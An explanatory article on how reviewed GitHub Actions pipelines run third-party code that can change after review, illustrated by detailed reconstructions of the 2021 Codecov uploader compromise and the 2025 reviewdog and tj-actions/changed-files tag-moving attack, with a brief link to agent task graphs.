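# Compromised third-party steps in reviewed CI/CD pipelines, and what they mean for agent task graphs

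## What a pipeline file declares and what its steps run

In continuous integration, developers frequently merge their changes into one shared copy of a program, and a machine builds and tests the program after each change. In continuous deployment, the machine also releases the new version to users once the tests pass. The combination is called CI/CD. A team that works this way keeps its build, test and release instructions in a text file next to the program's code, so that colleagues can read and approve changes to the instructions just as they do changes to the program.

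A pipeline file declares a pipeline graph, which is a set of jobs and steps that build, test or deploy software, with their order and dependencies. People outside the team write much of the code that the steps run. Since 2021, attackers have repeatedly subverted reviewed pipelines by changing that outside code without changing the approved file. This weakness also matters for AI agents, because developers now write some agents' plans as agent task graphs, which have the same structure of tasks, dependencies and calls to outside tools.

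GitHub Actions, the automation service of the code-hosting site GitHub, is among the most used CI/CD platforms. *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (Houwing, 2026) reports that the service runs 71 million jobs a day, up from about 23 million in early 2024, and that its public catalogue has more than 30,000 reusable components.

### A pipeline with two jobs

GitHub calls a pipeline file a workflow. The small workflow below tests a website's code and then publishes the site. The owner `example-org` is invented.

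```yaml
name: Test and deploy

on:
  push:
    branches: [main]

permissions:
  contents: read

jobs:
  test:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v7
      - run: make test

  deploy:
    needs: test
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v7
      - uses: example-org/upload-site@v2
        with:
          key: ${{ secrets.CLOUD_KEY }}
```

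The file has two jobs, `test` and `deploy`, with two steps each. Microsoft's *Describe standard workflow syntax elements* defines a job as a group of steps that execute on the same machine. That machine is called the runner. A step is one node of work, which either executes the command after `run` or calls the action after `uses`. An action is a reusable component that a pipeline file calls by owner, name and reference. GitHub owns `actions/checkout`, which copies the project's files onto the runner. Someone else owns `example-org/upload-site`, so the last line calls a third-party step, whose code belongs to people the team that wrote this file does not control.

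Jobs run in parallel by default, GitHub's syntax reference explains, and the keyword `needs` puts them in order. That gives the file this graph:

```
push to main
     |
     v
+-- test ----------------+          +-- deploy -----------------+
|  checkout -> make test | --needs->|  checkout -> upload-site  |
+------------------------+          +---------------------------+
```

A run begins when a developer pushes an approved change to `main`, the project's primary branch. GitHub matches the push against the `on` section and sends the `test` job to a new virtual machine, along with the credentials the job may use. The runner downloads and executes the checkout action, then executes `make test`, which runs the tests listed in the project's build file. If the command returns an error, the job fails and GitHub skips `deploy`. Otherwise GitHub starts a second, empty machine for `deploy`, which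 must check out the files again before `upload-site` can use the cloud key to copy the site to its host. The runner reports logs and status to GitHub throughout. Fares, Gamage and Baudry (2026), in *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows*, describe the same cycle and add that a runner may also write results back to the repository, if its permissions allow, or publish packages elsewhere.

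Most real files are simpler than this one. Abrokwah and Ghaleb (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows*, measured 27,863 workflow files from 7,668 Java, Python and C++ projects. The median file had one job, and the median number of steps was four in Java projects, five in Python and six in C++. A colleague can read such a file in a minute or two. The files also rely heavily on actions from outside the project, so a short file can run a lot of code that doesn't appear in it.

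### References, and when the runner looks them up

The text after the @ sign in a call is the reference, which selects the version to run. References come from Git, the version-control software that underlies GitHub. Git stores a project's history as a chain of commits, each a snapshot of the files. A branch names the newest commit in a line of work and moves forward with each new commit. A tag is a readable label, such as `v7.0.1`, that a maintainer attaches to one commit and can later move to another. A commit hash is a 40-character fingerprint that Git computes from a commit's contents and history, so any change to the code produces a different hash.

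Van Kemenade (2026), in *Lock your GitHub Actions*, gives the same call in both styles:

```
actions/checkout@v7.0.1
actions/checkout@3d3c42e5aac5ba805825da76410c181273ba90b1
```

Both lines refer to the same code as long as nobody moves the tag. GitHub's security guidance warns that an attacker who gains access to an action's repository can move or delete its tags. To make the hash refer to different code, the attacker would have to construct a second valid Git object with the same hash. Developers call referring to an action by its hash "pinning". Tags are easier to read and update, and GitHub acknowledges that they are widely used.

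Tags also move for ordinary reasons. Maintainers commonly keep a short tag such as `v7` on the latest release of the seventh series, so that everyone who calls it gets bug fixes without editing anything. In June 2026, for example, GitHub released a version of its checkout action that refuses to fetch unreviewed code from strangers in certain dangerous situations, and announced that it would add the same check to the older versions still in support (GitHub, 2026). The newsletter Main Branch dates that addition to 20 July. Workflows that called a floating tag such as `actions/checkout@v4` got the new behaviour automatically, while those pinned to a hash had to upgrade, as the security company Socket pointed out. A pipeline that called `@v4` therefore ran one program on 19 July and another on 21 July, though nobody on its team had edited the file or approved anything. This change made those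 pipelines safer, but a hostile one would have reached them by the same route.

In its March security roadmap, GitHub (2026) wrote that action dependencies "are not deterministic and are resolved at runtime". Each run looks up the tag again and downloads whatever commit it points to at that moment, which may not be the commit it pointed to when the pipeline was reviewed.

### Code that the pipeline file never mentions

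An action can call other actions. Suppose the definition of `upload-site`, which sits in its owner's repository, reads as follows:

```yaml
# action.yml, in example-org/upload-site
runs:
  using: composite
  steps:
    - uses: another-org/setup-uploader@v1
    - run: uploader push ./site
      shell: bash
```

The pipeline now also depends on `another-org`, though its file doesn't mention it. Programmers call `setup-uploader` a transitive dependency, a component called by another component. A reviewer can find it by reading the action's definition in its repository, then the definitions of any actions it calls, and so on for every action in the file. If the team replaces `upload-site@v2` with a commit hash, it fixes the text of the definition above, but that text includes `setup-uploader@v1`, a tag that can still move. GitHub acknowledges in its roadmap that hashes help, but "transitive dependencies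 remain opaque".

Some steps bring in outside code with no reference at all:

```yaml
- run: curl -sSf https://example.com/report.sh | bash
```

This line downloads a script from a web address and runs it in the shell. The file records only the address, so whoever controls the server can replace the script between runs without any change appearing in the repository. The 2021 Codecov compromise exploited a script that many pipelines fetched this way. Even `make test`, which looks like the team's own work, often installs packages from public registries, and that third-party code then runs in the same job.

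### What a step can reach

A runner holds credentials as well as code. Secrets are credentials, such as cloud keys and access tokens, that a team stores in GitHub's settings and the pipeline makes available to its jobs. GitHub also creates a repository token (`GITHUB_TOKEN`) for each job, which lets the job's steps act on the project itself, for example by reading its files, labeling an issue or publishing a release.

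The steps of a job are barely isolated from one another. Each runs as its own process, but all of them share a workspace and file system, according to GitHub's *Actions Cheat Sheet*. One step can therefore read a file that an earlier step left, or replace a program that a later step will start. On GitHub's standard Linux runners, every step also has administrator rights, so it can read the memory of other processes, including that of the runner program, which holds the job's secrets.

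In the example file, the checkout step runs before `upload-site` on the same machine, so it could take `CLOUD_KEY` if its code turned malicious. A reviewer could easily miss this because the line that passes the key appears only under `upload-site`. The checkout step needs only to read one repository once, but the key lets its holder overwrite the public website. The repository token works in the same way. According to GitHub's syntax reference, when a team sets permissions for a job, every action and command in the job that uses the token gets them.

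It is less clear how many secrets a hostile step could collect. According to GitHub's security guidance, one hostile action in a workflow could read every secret the repository holds, and might use the token to change the project's files. Fares and colleagues describe narrower access, in which GitHub provides secrets only to authorised jobs at run time. That limit gives little protection to the typical file in Abrokwah and Ghaleb's sample, which has one job, so the outside actions, the team's own commands and all the credentials are on one machine.

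A step usually reaches more than its task needs because GitHub attaches rights to units larger than a step. The token belongs to a job, and secrets, as the March roadmap describes them, belong to a repository or a whole organisation. GitHub's hosted runners could at that time also open connections to any address on the internet, so stolen data was easy to send out. Houwing recounts that the repository token could originally read and write almost everything in a project. In February 2023 GitHub made it read-only by default, but only for new organisations and repositories, and older ones had to opt in. The example file limits the token with `contents: read`, which also removes every permission not listed. Abrokwah and Ghaleb found widespread gaps in how projects set permissions.

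### A stranger's proposal with the project's privileges

Anyone can copy a public project, change the copy (called a fork), and propose the change to the original project as a pull request. Teams want to run their tests on these proposals, which means running code from strangers. The usual trigger, `pull_request`, runs the proposal's version of the workflow file. To limit the risk when a proposal comes from a fork, GitHub supplies a read-only token and withholds the other secrets.

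Those precautions also stopped maintainers from automating small chores, such as labeling each new proposal. Houwing writes that GitHub added a second trigger, `pull_request_target`, in 2020 to solve this. It responds to the same events but runs the main repository's version of the workflow, with access to the repository's secrets and a token that can write. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that this is safe as designed because the workflow runs only code from the project's default branch, not code from the fork.

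The workflow stops being safe when its author adds a step that fetches the proposed code and another that runs it. Developers do this often, for example because their tests need a password to a private package registry. Even a step as simple as `make test` then runs commands from the stranger's build file with access to the project's secrets. GitHub calls this a "pwn request" and names it as the root cause of several supply-chain compromises. The checkout change of July 2026 was a defence against it. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announced that from that date the company would also block the trigger in public repositories unless their owners explicitly allow it. Private repositories keep the old behaviour.

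### What reviewers approve

A reviewer who accepts the example file knows for certain that only a push to `main` starts the pipeline, that `deploy` waits until `test` has reported success, that the repository token can only read the project's files, and that the file directly calls two actions, from two owners. GitHub enforces the trigger, the order and the token's permissions on every run, whatever code the steps contain, and any change to them has to appear in the file, where the next reviewer can see it. This prevents anyone from removing the deployment's dependence on its tests unnoticed, and it limits what a bad step can do with the token.

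The review approves the names of third-party steps but doesn't fix the code those names refer to. The maintainers of `upload-site` and `setup-uploader` choose that code and can change it after any review without telling anyone. Anyone who steals one of their passwords can do the same. GitHub (2026) explained in October, when it previewed lockfiles as a partial remedy, that tags and branches can move after a team reviews a workflow, "so a later run might execute different code". Attackers had used this gap in March 2025 to turn a popular action, `tj-actions/changed-files`, against tens of thousands of workflows. Lockfiles have been generally available since 28 October 2026, and teams can adopt them one workflow at a time (GitHub, 2026).

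GitHub's job ordering guarantees only that `test` reported success before `deploy` began. That report comes from code on the runner. If the checkout action changed overnight, it could alter the project's files or its test command before `make test` started, and the job would still pass.

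## Codecov, 2021: a script changed behind an unchanged address

Codecov is a company that reports code coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests run. After the tests run, a step in the customer's pipeline sends the results to Codecov. In 2021 many customers did this with the Bash Uploader, a script that Codecov published at a fixed web address. For two months that year, an attacker repeatedly altered the script at that address so that it copied credentials out of customers' pipelines.

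### A storage key in a public image

Codecov also offered a version of its service that customers could run on their own machines. It came as a Docker image, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. An image consists of layers, each recording the file changes made by one build instruction. If one instruction copies in a password and a later one deletes it, the password no longer appears in the finished program, but anyone who downloads the image can still extract it from the earlier layer.

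Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021) traces the attack to a mistake of this kind, a key to the company's Google Cloud Storage account left in an intermediate layer of a public image. The attacker extracted the key and used it to overwrite the uploader in Google's storage, which served the script directly to customers. The attacker didn't need access to Codecov's GitHub repository, where the uploader's public source code stayed clean.

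According to Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021), the attacker first altered the script on 31 January 2021. Codecov counted 108 periods before 1 April in which the altered script was online. Between them, the same address served the genuine version. A developer who downloaded the script to read it could easily have received the genuine version, and two runs of the same pipeline on the same day could have executed different code. Codecov could not identify the attacker.

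### The line that customers approved

The uploader's documentation, Codecov's *[Deprecating] Bash Uploader*, gave customers a single command to add to their pipelines. The invented workflow below, in the style of 2021, has it in the third step:

```yaml
jobs:
  test-and-deploy:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    env:
      CLOUD_KEY: ${{ secrets.CLOUD_KEY }}
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v2
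      - run: make test
      - run: bash <(curl -s https://codecov.io/bash)
      - run: ./deploy.sh
```

Codecov documented that the command "silently requests the latest version of the uploader" and executes it. A reviewer who approved the line in 2020 approved that behaviour, and the runner kept doing the same thing throughout the attack. A reviewer who also read the uploader's source on GitHub would have seen clean code, but the pipeline ran different code.

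The pipeline's results didn't show the compromise either. Codecov is confident that the attacker made only one change to the script, so the rest still found and uploaded the coverage reports.

Many customers never wrote the address in their files. They used a ready-made component that Codecov maintained, which was an action for GitHub, an "Orb" for CircleCI or a "Step" for Bitrise. All three downloaded the same script when they ran, so a file that called `codecov/codecov-action@v1` ran the altered script too. Pinning the action to a commit hash did not prevent this, because the pinned code still downloaded the script.

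Customers then had to work out which of their projects used which tool. *Codecov.io security incident*, a developer's message to the mailing list of the Python networking library Twisted, reviews the organisation's seven projects that used Codecov and concludes that three were at risk. One ran the script directly and had done so for only 19 days. The other two ran it through the GitHub Action. Most of the rest were not at risk because they used a separate Python uploader that did not rely on the script.

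### Why a coverage step could read deployment keys

The attacker's change sent an outside server the address of the repository that the pipeline was building and every environment variable available to the script. Environment variables are named values that an operating system gives a program when it starts. A program normally passes a copy of them to any program it launches, and CI/CD services commonly use them to deliver secrets.

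In the workflow above, the team set `CLOUD_KEY` for the whole job because `deploy.sh` needs it, so the runner also passes it to `make test` and the coverage upload, which don't need it. The uploader needed at most one secret, a token that identified the project to Codecov, and public projects on several services didn't need one. It did have a legitimate reason to read environment variables, because it used them to detect which CI/CD service it was running on.

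If the team had set `CLOUD_KEY` only for the deployment step, the altered script would not have captured it, because the script read only its own environment. It did not search the runner's memory or files, though a hostile step can.

Teams often store variables in a service's settings, so the pipeline file was a poor guide to what had leaked. Codecov advised customers to print the environment variables in every affected pipeline, judge how sensitive each value was, and replace anything private. Developers in the Julia programming language's forum thread *Codecov Bash uploader security notice* discussed one such value, a key that many Julia projects used to publish their documentation. The key had write access to a project's whole repository, and one participant pointed out that a thief could push changes anywhere in it, including the main branch if the owners had not protected it.

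### What the stolen credentials opened

HashiCorp, which makes software for managing servers and cloud services, ran the uploader in a small subset of its pipelines. HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2021-12* (2021) reports that the environment variables in those pipelines included the private key the company used to sign its products' checksums. A checksum is a fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and customers used the signed checksums to confirm that a download was genuine. An attacker with the key could have made a counterfeit product pass that check, but would still have had to get customers to download it.

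HashiCorp found no sign that anyone had misused the key or tampered with its code, but it still revoked the key, re-signed most of its existing releases, and published five patched versions of Terraform, its tool for setting up cloud infrastructure. Terraform needed the patches because it checks signatures automatically and had to recognize the new key. The change also affected companies that built on Terraform. Harness' *HashiCorp Terraform GPG rotation Codecov vulnerability* told customers of Armory Spinnaker, a deployment product, that they would need newer Terraform versions, which the product's latest releases did not yet include.

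As soon as Codecov warned Twilio, whose services let programs send messages and make calls, the company replaced the credentials it thought were exposed. A week later, on 22 April, GitHub told Twilio that someone had used a stolen Twilio token to copy a set of the company's repositories before Codecov's warning. One of them contained a small number of customers' email addresses.

The security company Rapid7 (2021) used the script on a single server, which built internal tools for a service that monitors customers' systems for attacks. An outsider accessed a small subset of the repositories for those tools and found internal credentials and alert data for some customers.

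At Twilio and Rapid7, the attacker went from a pipeline's environment to private source code, and from there to customer data. Twilio described its affected pipelines as outside the critical path for its communication services, and Rapid7 did not use Codecov on any server that handled product code. A security team that reviewed only its most important pipelines would have missed these.

The total number of victims is unknown. When Rapid7 published its notice in May 2021, The Record's *Security firm Rapid7 says Codecov hackers accessed some of its source code* counted four companies that had publicly admitted harm, the fourth being the cloud provider Confluent. That count is a minimum because it includes only companies that discovered an intrusion and announced it. Cybersecurity Help's *HashiCorp discloses security incident following Codecov supply-chain attack* repeats an earlier report that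 the attackers had reached hundreds of customers' networks, but does not give the basis for that figure.

### The customer who compared checksums

Codecov learned of the attack from a customer on the morning of 1 April. It had long published checksums of the uploader on GitHub, and this customer routinely compared them with the checksum of each copy it downloaded. When the two differed, the customer emailed Codecov, which removed the malicious change.

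The comparison worked because the script was in Google's storage and its checksums were on GitHub. The stolen key gave access to the storage but not to GitHub. If Codecov had kept the checksums beside the script, the attacker could have replaced both, and the altered file would have passed.

A month later, Hu (2021) set out the check for other customers in *Validating the Bash Script on CI*. The pipeline saves the script to a file without running it, reads the version number in the file, fetches the checksums that Codecov published on GitHub for that version, and computes its own. It runs the script only if they match. Although the version number comes from the file being checked, an altered script would still have to match the checksum published for the version number it carries, so the most an attacker could pass off is an outdated genuine copy.

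A matching checksum shows that the download is the file Codecov published, but not that anyone on the customer's team has read that version. A malicious change would still pass the check if the attacker had also taken over Codecov's GitHub repository.

Codecov has not published how many customers ran the check, but it took 60 days for one of them to report a mismatch. In its post-mortem, Codecov admitted that it had not properly documented the procedure. Two months after the incident, it also conceded that some of its own integrations had not used the check. A customer who called the GitHub Action might reasonably have assumed that Codecov verified its own script, but Codecov's *Releases* show that the action gained this feature only in version 1.4.0, after the attack.

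The check was also more trouble than the command it protected, since Hu's version for GitHub Actions takes ten lines instead of two. Skilled teams went without it. Stinner (2021) reported in *Code coverage on the CI* that the Python language's pipelines were still running the script unchecked on 29 April, two weeks after Codecov's public warning.

False alarms frustrate the teams that do use such checks. Within days of version 1.4.0's release, builds began to fail with a message telling users to contact Codecov's security team immediately. The failure output reproduced in Lightrun's *Action failed* shows that the script's checksum was correct. The published list had a second entry, for a different file, and the comparison treated the extra line as a mismatch.

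Similar failures have continued with the uploader's successors, which also check a digital signature. On 23 April 2026, after Codecov republished some releases, the integrity check blocked uploads for 19 minutes (Pingoru, *Integrity verification on the CLI/Action is failing and blocking uploads to Codecov*, 2026). On 6 June the public key for verifying signatures disappeared from its host site, and uploads through the GitHub Action, the Orb and the Step failed widely (Pingoru, *Codecov uploaders (Action/Orb/Step) fail gpg verification*, 2026).

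Some teams respond to a failed check by bypassing it. After the June failure, the developer nanasess (2026), in *ci*, proposed that an e-commerce project download Codecov's tool from a different source, an option that Codecov documents as bypassing integrity checking. A Codecov developer, thomasrockhu-codecov (2025), in *fix*, also proposed retrying when the key download fails, with a final error message that points users to the setting for skipping validation. A broken check and a tampered file both stop the upload, and a team under pressure to release can easily bypass the check in either case.

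### Which remedies would have stopped the attack

Codecov rebuilt its public Docker images without intermediate layers and deleted the old ones. This would have prevented the attack, since the attacker got the storage key from such a layer. But anyone who obtained a storage key another way could still have overwritten the script.

Several other measures would have shortened the attack without preventing it. Codecov set up alerts for any change to the stored script, which could have exposed the first alteration on 31 January, but pipelines that ran before staff responded would still have sent out their secrets. The company also revoked the stolen key, replaced its other keys and built a tool to track them and enforce regular replacement. Regular replacement would have blocked the attack only if the key had been replaced after it leaked and before the attacker first used it.

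Earlier disclosure might also have limited the damage. Codecov told its customers on 15 April, two weeks after it learned of the attack, and said it had been investigating and working with law enforcement. On 29 April it began naming the specific variables that had leaked. The next day CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, issued an alert, *Codecov Releases New Detections for Supply Chain Compromise* (2021), urging all users to review the new information. Twilio's notice does not date the copying of its repositories closely enough to show whether a warning on 1 April would have prevented it.

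Remedies that change what a customer's pipeline runs offer stronger protection. Once the GitHub Action, the Orb and the Step verified the script themselves, a script altered only in Google's storage would have failed the check in every pipeline that called them. Customers who used the original one-line command got this protection only if they added the check by hand.

Codecov soon removed the download for GitHub users. *Pull in bash script and bump to 1.5.0* (thomasrockhu, 2021) put a copy of the script in the action's own repository, where an attacker with the storage key could not have changed it. This version of the action was released on 3 May 2021. Pipelines that called `@v1` received it automatically, but those pinned to an older version had to change their files, as *Upgrade codecov-action version* (Ragnarök) did for one project.

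Codecov later replaced the script with a new uploader, a program that it signs with a private key, and version 2 of the action went back to downloading it during each run. The signature would have stopped the 2021 attacker, who could replace a stored file but not sign it. In *Security*, the developer mhils (2021) complained in October 2021 that this download undermined pinning, and added in November that anyone who obtained Codecov's signing key could still swap the file and the action would accept it. Codecov's own script had exposed a HashiCorp signing key of this kind that spring. The developer asked Codecov to write the expected checksum of one uploader version into the action, so that even a correctly signed substitute would fail. As of June 2026, the action's documentation still gave "latest" as the default version to download.

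## tj-actions, 2025: version tags moved to hostile code through a chain of dependencies

On 14 March 2025, every published version of the action `tj-actions/changed-files` began printing its users' secrets into their pipeline logs. More than 23,000 repositories used the action, which lists the files that a commit or pull request changes so that a pipeline can run only the checks those files need. The attacker needed three access tokens and used each one to break into the project that held the next, whereas the Codecov attacker needed only one leaked key.

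Gil, Hahami and colleagues reconstructed the attack's route in *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, working backwards through deleted accounts, forks and workflow logs. They did this for Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. According to SecurityWeek's *Compromised SpotBugs Token Led to GitHub Actions Supply Chain Hack* (2025), they confirmed the findings with the maintainers of SpotBugs and reviewdog, two of the projects involved. Times are in UTC.

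```
spotbugs/sonar-findbugs           SpotBugs maintainer's token, stolen 6 Dec 2024
        |
        v
spotbugs/spotbugs                 reviewdog maintainer's token, stolen 11 March 2025
        |
        v
reviewdog/action-setup            tag v1 moved to hostile code, 11 March
        |
        v
tj-actions/eslint-changed-files   calls reviewdog/action-setup@v1
        |
        v
tj-actions/changed-files          bot account's token, stolen 11 March
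        |
        v
coinbase/agentkit, then every pipeline that called changed-files by tag, 14 March
```

### A personal token in a shared workflow

SpotBugs searches Java programs for bugs. On 28 November 2024, one of its maintainers was having trouble with the pipeline of a related project, `spotbugs/sonar-findbugs`, and changed a workflow there to use their personal access token. Such a token lets a program act on GitHub with the token owner's rights. Unlike a job's repository token, it can cover several projects and may last for months.

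The workflow used the `pull_request_target` trigger and also ran the proposed code, a combination that enables the attacks GitHub calls "pwn requests". This let anyone with a GitHub account run code in the workflow. On 6 December someone using an account called randolzfow, since deleted, opened a pull request that altered `mvnw`, the script that starts the project's build. The approved workflow then built the project with the altered script on a machine that held the maintainer's token, and the attacker stole the token.

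The attacker then waited three months. At 10:50 on 11 March 2025 they used the token to add a new account, jurkaofavak, as a member of the main repository, `spotbugs/spotbugs`. Two minutes later that account pushed a branch containing the attacker's workflow file and deleted it one second after that, when GitHub had already started the run. The workflow gathered all the repository's secrets, encrypted them so that only the attacker could read them, and saved the result as a downloadable file.

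The attacker wrote a whole pipeline, and GitHub ran it because a project member had pushed it. No outside step had changed in this case, and anyone reading the workflow files on the main branch would have found them unchanged. One of the secrets was the personal token of a developer who maintained both SpotBugs and reviewdog.

### Reviewdog's v1 tag

Reviewdog posts the findings of code-checking tools as comments on pull requests, and `reviewdog/action-setup` installs it on a runner. The attacker could use the stolen token to push tags to that repository. At 17:06 on the same day, they forked it under another throwaway account and prepared the hostile code there. GitHub also serves a fork's commits under the original project's name (developers call these impostor commits), so the attacker didn't have to add anything to reviewdog's own branches. At 18:42 they moved the `v1` tag to a hostile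 commit, and at 20:31 they moved it back to a clean one.

For those 110 minutes, a pipeline that called `reviewdog/action-setup@v1` ran an altered installation script. The script searched the runner's memory for secrets and printed them, encoded, in the workflow's log, which anyone can read on a public project. Wiz's *New GitHub Action supply chain attack* (2025) takes the quick reversal as a sign that the attacker had achieved a narrow goal and wanted to stay hidden.

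Reviewdog's maintainers at first suspected that the attacker had gained access through one of the project's automatic invitations. Sharma (2025), in *reviewdog GitHub Actions are compromised*, reports that the project automatically invited contributors to a team with write access to its actions, and that the team had grown to 118 people. With GitHub's help, the maintainers later established that the attacker had taken over an existing maintainer's access rather than using an invitation. They ended the invitations anyway and withdrew write access from most contributors. Anyone who called `action-setup@v1` had been relying on all 118 people to keep their tokens safe, and in this case also on the secrets of a Java tool that one of them maintained staying safe.

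The team had little chance of noticing that the tags had moved. Gil and colleagues point out that GitHub doesn't record tag pushes in the audit log of organisations on its free plan. A commit that exists only in a fork also leaves no new branch or pull request to look at.

Some pipelines ran the hostile script even though their files never mentioned `action-setup`. Five other reviewdog actions, including `action-shellcheck` and `action-typos`, call it to install reviewdog. Wiz warned that users of these actions could have been affected regardless of the version they had named. A team that had pinned `action-typos` to a commit hash still ran whatever `action-setup@v1` pointed to, as in the invented example of `upload-site` and its hidden `setup-uploader`. Reviewdog's maintainers later replaced the tags in all their repositories with commit hashes.

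### A token in the action's own tests

The project that maintains `changed-files` also publishes `tj-actions/eslint-changed-files`, which runs the JavaScript checker ESLint on altered files. That action called `reviewdog/action-setup@v1`. The maintainers used `eslint-changed-files` in the pipeline that tests `changed-files`, and gave it a personal token belonging to the project's bot account.

A reviewer of that pipeline would have seen a step from the team's own organisation, `tj-actions`, and had little reason to think of it as outside code. The pipeline ran on 11 March, while reviewdog's tag pointed to the hostile commit. The runner fetched `eslint-changed-files`, then `action-setup`, and then executed the altered installation script on a machine that held the bot's token, which could write to the `changed-files` repository.

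The users of `changed-files` had even less chance of foreseeing this, because reviewdog's code ran only in the project's tests, not in the action they called. A careful user could have read the whole action, and the definition of every action it called, without coming across reviewdog. To find the weak point, they would have had to inspect how the project tested its own code and which credentials it used there.

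The two compromises have separate entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of security flaws: CVE-2025-30154 for `reviewdog/action-setup` and CVE-2025-30066 for `changed-files`. According to CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), the first "potentially enabled" the second. But Gil and colleagues write that they can confirm the connection, and the dates and access rights fit it. The maintainers of `changed-files` revoked the bot's token and told users that they would no longer use personal tokens in any of their projects, according to SC Media's *Thousands of GitHub repositories' secrets exposed by supply chain compromise*.

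### The attempt on Coinbase

The attacker targeted Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, before the wider attack on 23,000 repositories. On 7 March a Coinbase maintainer added a workflow that called `tj-actions/changed-files@v39` to `coinbase/agentkit`, an open-source toolkit that lets AI agents carry out blockchain transactions. Four days later, after three months of apparent inactivity, the attacker used the SpotBugs token. Gil and colleagues suggest that the attacker had been watching for a valuable project to adopt `changed-files`. The dates fit this explanation, but there is no direct evidence for it.

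On 12 March the attacker forked three Coinbase projects within four minutes, then worked only with `agentkit`. They also forked `changed-files` and practised creating and deleting tags there, including `v39`. Wiz, which examined the accounts, thinks the attacker is active in the cryptocurrency world, speaks French and English, and works European or African hours.

At 15:10 on 14 March, Coinbase's workflow downloaded and ran a hostile commit written to target that repository. The commit carried the name of GitHub's automation account. Coinbase had given the workflow permission to write to every part of the repository, so the leaked token had the same permission.

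How the hostile commit got into that run is not entirely clear. In their summary, Gil and colleagues write that the attacker moved a tag in `changed-files`, which would mean the approved line ran new code without anyone editing it. But they also found commits in the attacker's fork of `agentkit` that replaced the tag in the workflow file with the hash of the hostile commit. Wiz found a workflow log tied to a commit that impersonated a Coinbase employee, and calls this a parallel attempt. The attacker may well have tried both a moved tag and an edited copy of the workflow file.

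An outside researcher alerted Coinbase, and a maintainer deleted the workflow at 16:37, 87 minutes after the run. Coinbase told Gil and colleagues that the attack had not damaged `agentkit` or any other Coinbase asset, and the public evidence is consistent with that. Gil's team found no tampering in a release tag that the attacker had been experimenting with, and concluded that the attacker had been unable to use Coinbase's secrets or publish packages. If the leaked token was the one GitHub issues for each job, as the workflow's settings suggest, it would have expired when the job ended.

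Twenty minutes after Coinbase deleted its workflow, the attacker widened the attack to everyone else using tj-actions. Nobody has explained why. Gil and colleagues find it odd that someone who had spent months covering their tracks would print stolen secrets in public logs, where the theft was bound to be discovered.

### Why old versions were not safe

At 16:57 on 14 March the attacker replaced the tags of `changed-files`. Esler (2025), in *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*, reported to a security mailing list that all 361 tagged versions, including `v1.0.0` and `v44.5.1`, pointed to the same hostile commit.

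A team that calls `changed-files@v44.5.1` has usually tested that version and decided to stay on it. A version tag can be moved to different code, but many developers assume that a numbered release can't change. Snyk's *Reconstructing the TJ Actions Changed Files GitHub Actions Compromise* (2025) calls this "magical thinking". The attacker left the original code of version 44.5.1 intact but moved its tag to a malicious commit, so the next run that asked for `v44.5.1` received that commit. Pipelines ran the same malicious code whether they had stayed on version 1 for years or upgraded the day before.

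Delaying upgrades out of caution therefore did not protect teams. A GitHub spokesperson, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Impact, Root Cause of GitHub Actions Supply Chain Hack Revealed*, advised users always to review an action before updating to a new version. That advice did not help people who called the action by tag, because they had not updated anything.

For the same reason, version numbers did not reliably show who had been exposed. OSV's *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source software flaws, lists every version up to 45.0.7 as affected and 46.0.1 as the fix, although the genuine 45.0.7 contained no hostile code. A pipeline was at risk if it ran between 14 and 15 March and called the action by a tag. After GitHub restored the repository with clean tags, OSV advised people who used tags that they did not need to change their pipeline files but should still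 check their logs and replace any exposed secrets.

The altered pipelines mostly kept working. In Snyk's harmless reconstruction, the step completed its normal task and the log had one extra line of encoded text. GitHub replaces known secrets in logs with asterisks. It masked the secret where the workflow passed it to the action, but didn't recognise the encoded copy in the same log. GitGuardian (2025), which makes tools for finding leaked credentials, compared logs from before and during the attack and found that a run with no secrets to steal differed only by two blank lines.

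### Was the hostile commit ever merged?

The commit was titled "chore(deps): lock file maintenance (#2460)" and listed Renovate, a bot that many projects use to update their dependencies, as its author, so it looked like routine maintenance. Researchers disagree about how it got into the repository.

Gil and colleagues write that the attacker added the malicious commit to a genuine Renovate pull request, which the project was set up to merge automatically. On that account, the hostile code entered `changed-files` through the project's normal process. Snyk instead describes an orphan commit, one that belonged to no branch. Sharma (2025), in *Harden-Runner detection*, writes that the attacker created the commit outside the repository and that GitHub marked it as unverified, meaning it had no valid signature. Renovate's maintainer, writing partly from memory in the discussion *Tj-actions/changed-files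 GitHub Action Compromised*, also calls it an orphan commit and adds that the real bot signs its commits.

The hostile commit was probably an orphan, meaning that no branch contained it. Renovate's maintainer explains that the attacker copied the most recent genuine commit in the repository, which had come from Renovate. That would explain why the hostile commit's title included a pull request number, and why the project seemed to have merged the hostile code with that pull request. The attack did not need a merge, since a tag can point to a commit outside any branch. Gil and colleagues' own summary of the final step mentions only the moved tags. Outsiders can no longer easily check, because GitHub restored the repository without the commit.

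If the commit was an orphan, someone who followed every change to the main branch of `changed-files` that week would have missed it. The forged author was probably meant to fool people who looked up the commit itself, and Renovate's maintainer doubts that many of them would have noticed the missing signature.

### An unexpected connection

StepSecurity, a company that sells pipeline protection, discovered the attack. Its tool Harden-Runner runs as a step in a job and records the outside addresses that the job contacts. On 14 March it flagged `gist.githubusercontent.com`, an address that pipelines using `changed-files` did not normally contact. GitHub uses that address to serve short files that its users share. The hostile commit contained only the first part of the attack and downloaded the rest from there.

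Sharma's times are probably approximate. He puts the start of the incident at around 16:00, nearly an hour before the push that both Esler and Gil and colleagues record, and says StepSecurity had confirmed by 17:00 that most versions were compromised, which would be only minutes after that push. By 20:00 StepSecurity had found several public repositories with secrets in their logs. GitHub took the action offline the next day, at about 10:30 according to Wiz's *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files supply chain attack* (2025) and 14:00 according to Sharma, and restored it without the hostile code at about 22:00. Pipelines that called the action by tag were therefore exposed for between 17 and 21 hours, whereas Codecov's altered script had remained in use for two months.

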